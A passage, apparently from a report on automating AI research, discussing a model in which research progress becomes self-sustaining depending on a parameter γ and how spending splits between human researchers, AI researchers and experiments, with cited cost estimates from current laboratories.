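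| None | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.200 | Yes |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.134 | No |

The outcome depends heavily on whether research is fully automated, meaning that AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. With full automation, Jaffe and Sherburn find that progress sustains itself if γ is above about 0.21, which covers most of the range from 0.15 to 0.3. This holds for almost any division of the money between AI researchers and experiments. If a third of the money still goes to people, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of the range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

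Today's laboratories are much closer to the second case. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, and another that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A laboratory can stop paying human researchers only when its AI systems can also choose the problems, an ability TasteVal does not test.
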